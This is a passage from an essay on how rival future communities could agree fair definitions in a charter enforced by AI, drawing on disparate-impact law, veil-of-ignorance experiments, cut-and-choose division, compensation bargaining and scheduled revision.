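The test is harder to apply when communities swap beliefs than when they swap ships. A grower who took on the objectors' beliefs would reject a charter that permits the contests, and an objector who took on the growers' beliefs might reject one that bans them. A community that believes in conquest would reject any ban on invasion. If one failure were enough to reject a clause, no charter would survive. The drafters could swap only wealth and size, but then the test would ignore the objectors' main complaint.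 It seems better to require a justification for any clause that fails. The drafters also judge their own answers, and people who have never been short of light may be bad at imagining it.

### Running the same disputes under rival definitions

Comparing versions of a definition relies less on imagination. Someone collects a set of disputes, decides each one under several definitions and records who wins. The table shows the results for four disputes and three definitions of harm, assuming that the fuel belongs to the growers and that losses of resources are measured from the record date.

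| Dispute | Only violence and theft count | Any loss of resources counts | Unwelcome effects of every kind count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The growers' structures shade the commune | Growers win | Commune wins | Commune wins |
| Commune members carry off the growers' fuel | Growers win | Growers win | Growers win |
| The objectors complain about distant contests | Growers win | Growers win | Objectors win |
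| The growers complain that the objectors' campaigns cost them recruits | Objectors win | Objectors win | Growers win |

The growers win three disputes under the narrowest definition and two under each of the others, so the commune would lose one more dispute under the narrow wording. The fuel dispute has the same outcome under every definition, so nobody needs to argue about the definition because of it.

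The totals can mislead, though, because some disputes matter more than others. The objectors win exactly one dispute under each definition, but under the broadest one they end the contests and lose the right to campaign, which they may consider a very good exchange. So the disputes need to be weighted, and the communities will disagree about the weights.

Whoever chooses the disputes can also affect the result. If the growers filled the list with thefts of fuel, all three definitions would look much the same. Each community could submit an equal number of disputes, and an AI could forecast thousands more. But two definitions that agree on every dispute anyone can foresee may still differ in 300 years, over a technology nobody has thought of yet.

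### Measuring unequal effects

Once a charter is in force, the communities can count its actual results instead of forecasting them. American employment law is a model for this. The Duke Power Company, in North Carolina, required applicants to have a high school diploma or pass a general intelligence test for jobs that it had formerly given only to white employees. Black applicants failed to meet these requirements much more often than white applicants, partly because they had gone to inferior segregated schools. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation", even if the employer meant no harm.

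The employer can defend such a practice by showing that it relates to job performance. Duke Power could not show this, because employees without the diploma had continued to do the work well. This rule suits a charter in one respect, because intentions are hard to prove. A community that suspects bias would have to show only an unequal effect, and the builders would then have to justify the clause.

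The law also needs a way to decide how much inequality is too much. The guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), compare the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. If one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally take this as evidence of an adverse impact. Suppose 90 per cent of the growers' valid complaints to the enforcer succeed and 60 per cent of the commune's do. The ratio is

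60 / 90 ≈ 0.67

which is below 0.8, so the commune has grounds to ask why.

But the result depends on which complaints count as valid. Suppose each community brought 100 complaints that a panel of outsiders considers valid, and the commune's 40 failures were all about lost light. If the charter doesn't count lost light as harm, those 40 complaints aren't valid under its definition. The commune then won 60 out of 60, the ratio becomes 90 / 100 = 0.9, and the charter passes. A test that uses the charter's own definition can show that the enforcer applies it unevenly, but not that the definition itself is slanted. Showing that requires an outside standard of validity, which is what the communities disagree about.

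Counting every complaint as valid doesn't help much, because a community could file hundreds of hopeless ones to make itself look badly treated. Conversely, if the commune learns that complaints about light always fail and stops making them, its success rate will rise. The EEOC guidelines partly address this by allowing a smaller gap to count if the employer's actions have discouraged a group from applying. They also warn against relying on small numbers. If each community had brought only ten complaints, nine successes against six could easily be luck.

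A more basic objection to judging rules by ratios is that people may correct the ratio without correcting the unfairness. An enforcer ordered to keep the ratio at 0.8 could reject 15 more of every hundred valid complaints from the growers, since 60 / 75 = 0.8, and nobody in the commune would be better off. The US Justice Department made a similar objection in June 2026 when it declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that they pressured employers into racial discrimination. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the law has never required racial proportions and that the department offers no evidence that the law forces anyone to discriminate, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points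 out that the department's opinion leaves the statute unchanged and that people can still bring their own claims. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

Both the guidelines and the department's opinion take alternatives into account. Under the guidelines, an employer with two roughly equally good selection methods should use the one with less adverse impact. The department would require the complainant to identify an alternative that works as well and produces less inequality. A charter could borrow either version. The stated purpose of the on-board clause was to stop robots from claiming regions where nobody intends to live. Dividing the matter by headcount, and cancelling any claim that nobody had settled within 50 years, would also do that, and would start each community with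 100 units. The growers would then have to explain what else their clause was for.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

These tests can expose a slanted definition, but the communities still have to choose a better one. The best-known procedure for fair choice comes from John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They would know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, sex, talents, generation, religion or idea of a good life. They couldn't slant the rules in their own favour because they wouldn't know which rules would benefit them. Rawls thought that people in this position would give priority to the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the rules that produced the highest total well-being.

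*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for a bonus, some in rich fields and some in poor ones. Participants chose one of two principles for an AI assistant to follow. It could help the worst-off members, or it could collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest fields. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterwards.

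In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, but with about 200 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. Two studies with more than 700 people each gave smaller, more reliable ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. If people were evenly split without the veil, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 per cent chose to help the worst-off behind it. The effect also appeared in a smaller study whose participants knew that the other players were bots.

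People also tended to stand by a choice they had made behind the veil. The researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some people in the second study had chosen to help the worst-off but would now have gained by switching. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had not. This is encouraging for a charter, because its founders will eventually find out who they are. But the extra round was hypothetical, and participants could win at most £1.50 from harvesting.

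Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness explained about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained 6.5 per cent. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just helped the worst-off will naturally call that choice fair.

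The fifth study may matter most for definitions. It replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the results, and the veil then had no clear effect. The study had only 235 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. If the result holds, whoever words the options for people behind the veil can influence what they choose.

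Participants also had only two principles to choose from. An older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, which *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) adapts for groups of AI agents, let 34 groups of five students choose among four principles for distributing income. Two resembled Rawls's and Harsanyi's. The others maximised average income subject to a guaranteed minimum or to a cap on inequality. Weidinger and colleagues report that this line of research found support for mixed principles, which combine a minimum with some maximising. Behind a veil, the three communities might likewise prefer a guaranteed supply of light to strict equality.

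Frohlich and Oppenheimer told their students how likely they were to land in each of five income classes, from 5 per cent for one class to 50 per cent for another. Someone would have to set similar odds for a veil of ignorance covering the three communities. Suppose there are four million growers, one million people in each of the other two communities, and 300 units to divide.

| Division | Units per million growers | Units per million in the other communities | Average if the chooser could be any person | Average if the chooser could belong to any community |
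|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for communities | 25 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Equal shares for people | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Someone who follows Rawls and looks at the worst position will choose equal shares for people. Someone who follows Harsanyi and looks at the average will be indifferent if they are equally likely to be any person, but will choose equal shares for communities if they are equally likely to be in any community. If copies don't count as people, nobody behind the veil needs to worry about turning out to be one. So the communities would need at least a provisional definition of membership before they could use a veil to choose definitions.

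The veil works well against deliberate slanting if people can really be put behind it, and in the experiments it favoured the worst-off. But builders can't forget that they are builders. *Justice After Identity* (2026) objects that a wealthy person who reasons behind the veil still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy. It suggests that large language models change this problem because they could be impartial in a way people can't, though everything they know comes from human culture. An AI might be a useful substitute for founders who don't know which community they belong to, but not if the growers had trained it.

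### Drafting without knowing who will gain

Two children can share a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. A charter could work the same way if one community drafts it and another chooses its place under it. If the growers divide a region into three lots and choose last, they have good reason to make the lots equal.

This procedure needs no judge, but it favours a drafter who knows what the other side wants. Suppose the growers divide 200 units of matter and the commune's founding site into two lots, and the commune chooses one. The site is worth 60 units to the commune and nothing to the growers. If the growers don't know this, they will probably put 100 units in each lot, and the commune will take the one with the site. If they know, they can put the site with 75 units and leave 125 in the other lot. The commune values these lots at 135 and 125, so it takes the one with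 the site, and the growers keep 125 units. A community with the best AI advisers would therefore prefer to draft.

The procedure also works much better for plots of land than for definitions, because the commune can pick a plot but not the growers' ability to copy themselves. If the commune instead chooses between two complete charters, the growers can write two that both suit them.

Communities could also fix the definitions early, before anyone knows who will benefit. In the police-chief experiment, committing to criteria in advance eliminated the discrimination. For the three communities, a long delay before the region opens could have the same effect. In the earlier example, first arrival benefited the growers only if their chance of keeping their lead in ships was above one in three. If the region stays closed for 50 years, their chance may fall below that, leaving them no selfish reason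 to prefer first arrival.

Delaying the date when definitions take effect makes the choice fairer only if the delay makes the future harder to predict. A community that knows from the start that it will multiply, and expects its lead to grow steadily, would welcome a late date. Definitions fixed early also become outdated, especially a definition of "person" written before anyone had copied a mind. Fixing them early favours the communities that can best predict the future and burdens those whose way of life doesn't exist yet.

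### Paying for a favourable wording

The communities could also bargain openly over each definition. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman expects the major powers to reach compromises this way, with AI helping to find them. He compares this to the American states' dispute over equal or proportional representation, which ended with an equal number of senators for each state and a House based on population. He also wants each power to be able to check that the builders trained the enforcer on the text that everyone signed. Without such a check, the builders might train it on different definitions from the ones the communities negotiated.

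Compensation can make bargaining fairer. When the communities were equal in size, the first-arrival wording gave the growers 80 more units than a division by headcount, and gave the other two communities 40 fewer each. Suppose the growers can have that wording only if they compensate the other two for their losses. If a unit of matter is worth the same to everyone, the payments use up the growers' whole gain, and they have no reason to insist on the wording. If the growers can get twice as much out of each unit, their gain is worth 160 to them and they pay 80, so everyone can accept the deal. An offer to compensate is therefore a fairly good sign that a wording increases the total value and doesn't just transfer it between communities.

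Communities can also trade clauses that they value differently. The growers might give up the contests if the objectors accepted the growers' structures. But two communities can make such a trade at the expense of a third, for instance by agreeing that a common store belongs to nobody. The commune would therefore need a veto.

Bargaining does not remove the inequality between communities. Those that would do best without an agreement will get the best terms, unless the charter makes compensation compulsory. If it does, someone must choose the baseline for measuring losses. Compensation also does little for the objectors, who may refuse it.

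### Separate definitions for each pair

Perhaps the communities don't all need to share one definition. The growers and the commune could agree on one definition of blocking light, and the commune and the objectors on another. Communities with similar values could then adopt strict rules between themselves without imposing them on others.

If each pair of communities makes its own agreement, *n* communities need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, which is 3 for three communities and 499,500 for a thousand. AI negotiators could perhaps handle that many, but a large community could still offer all its neighbours the same terms and refuse to discuss them, as big companies do with customers.

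Some words can't be defined separately by each pair of communities. If a copy counts as a person under the growers' agreement with the commune but not under their agreement with the objectors, the enforcer still has to decide whether to stop someone from killing it. Agreements between two communities can also harm a third, as when the growers and the commune agree on structures that shade the objectors. The charter also needs a default definition for pairs that can't agree. If that default lets the growers block the light, they can decline to negotiate and block it anyway.

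### Fixed text and scheduled revision

A charter written by any of these procedures will eventually be out of date. It could schedule a revision, say every 30 years, so that the communities can correct mistakes and deal with inventions the founders didn't foresee. That would also lower the stakes of the first draft, since a community that loses an argument could try again.

But revision helps communities that can wait or organise. A mind that never dies can lose five revisions and win the sixth, while each generation in the commune has to learn the issue again. Half a million growers who all vote can defeat five million other people if only 400,000 of them vote. The growers could also time their copying so that their numbers peak just before each vote. Counting only those who were members at the previous revision would prevent this, but it would deny a vote to everyone who has arrived since.

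A fixed text avoids these manoeuvres and lets people plan. The growers might not build a structure that takes a century to pay for itself if the definition of harm could change in 30 years. But a fixed text favours whoever it already suits and preserves the founders' mistakes along with their good decisions.

The rule for failed negotiations matters as much as the date. Suppose the charter counts lost light as harm and every community must agree to any change. If the definition stays in force until they agree on a new one, the commune can keep it by refusing to agree, but if it expires unless they renew it, the same veto lets the growers get rid of it.

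An attempt at revision may also lead only to more meetings, as it did in 2025 when the members of the International Criminal Court reviewed its jurisdiction over the crime of aggression. A charter could reduce this risk by tying revision to evidence. For example, if one community's success rate fell below four-fifths of another's, the builders' successors would have to justify the definition or replace it. Someone would still have to decide which complaints were valid.

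### People who are not there to choose

Children not yet born and copies not yet made can't take part in these procedures by picking a lot, demanding compensation or signing an agreement. A revision may later give them a vote, but earlier people may have already divided up the matter by then.

The founders could appoint representatives for future people, or ask the enforcer to work out what those people would say. Either method is reasonable for basic needs, since nearly any future person will want air and light. Both are much less reliable for beliefs, because the charter helps to determine what kinds of people will exist. If the charter encourages copying, most future people may be growers who are glad that it did.

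The veil of ignorance seems more promising, because Rawls hid people's generation from them. But the charter also affects how many people there will be. Under one definition of membership, a region with 300 units might hold three million people with 100 units per million. Under another it might hold 1,026 million people with about 0.29 units per million. Someone who assumes that they will exist in either case will choose the first. Someone who imagines being any of the 1,026 million possible people has only a 3 in 1,026 chance of existing under the first definition, so their expected share is

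(3 / 1,026) × 100 ≈ 0.29

which is the same as under the second. The veil then can't settle the matter by comparing average shares. The chooser has to decide whether a life on so little is better than none, and whether people who never exist lose anything.

Tests of rival definitions can at least include future people. Whoever runs the tests can add a row for the growers' later copies and another for the commune's grandchildren, and forecast what each definition would leave them. These future people would still have no vote, but the founders could no longer say they hadn't known the likely effects on them.
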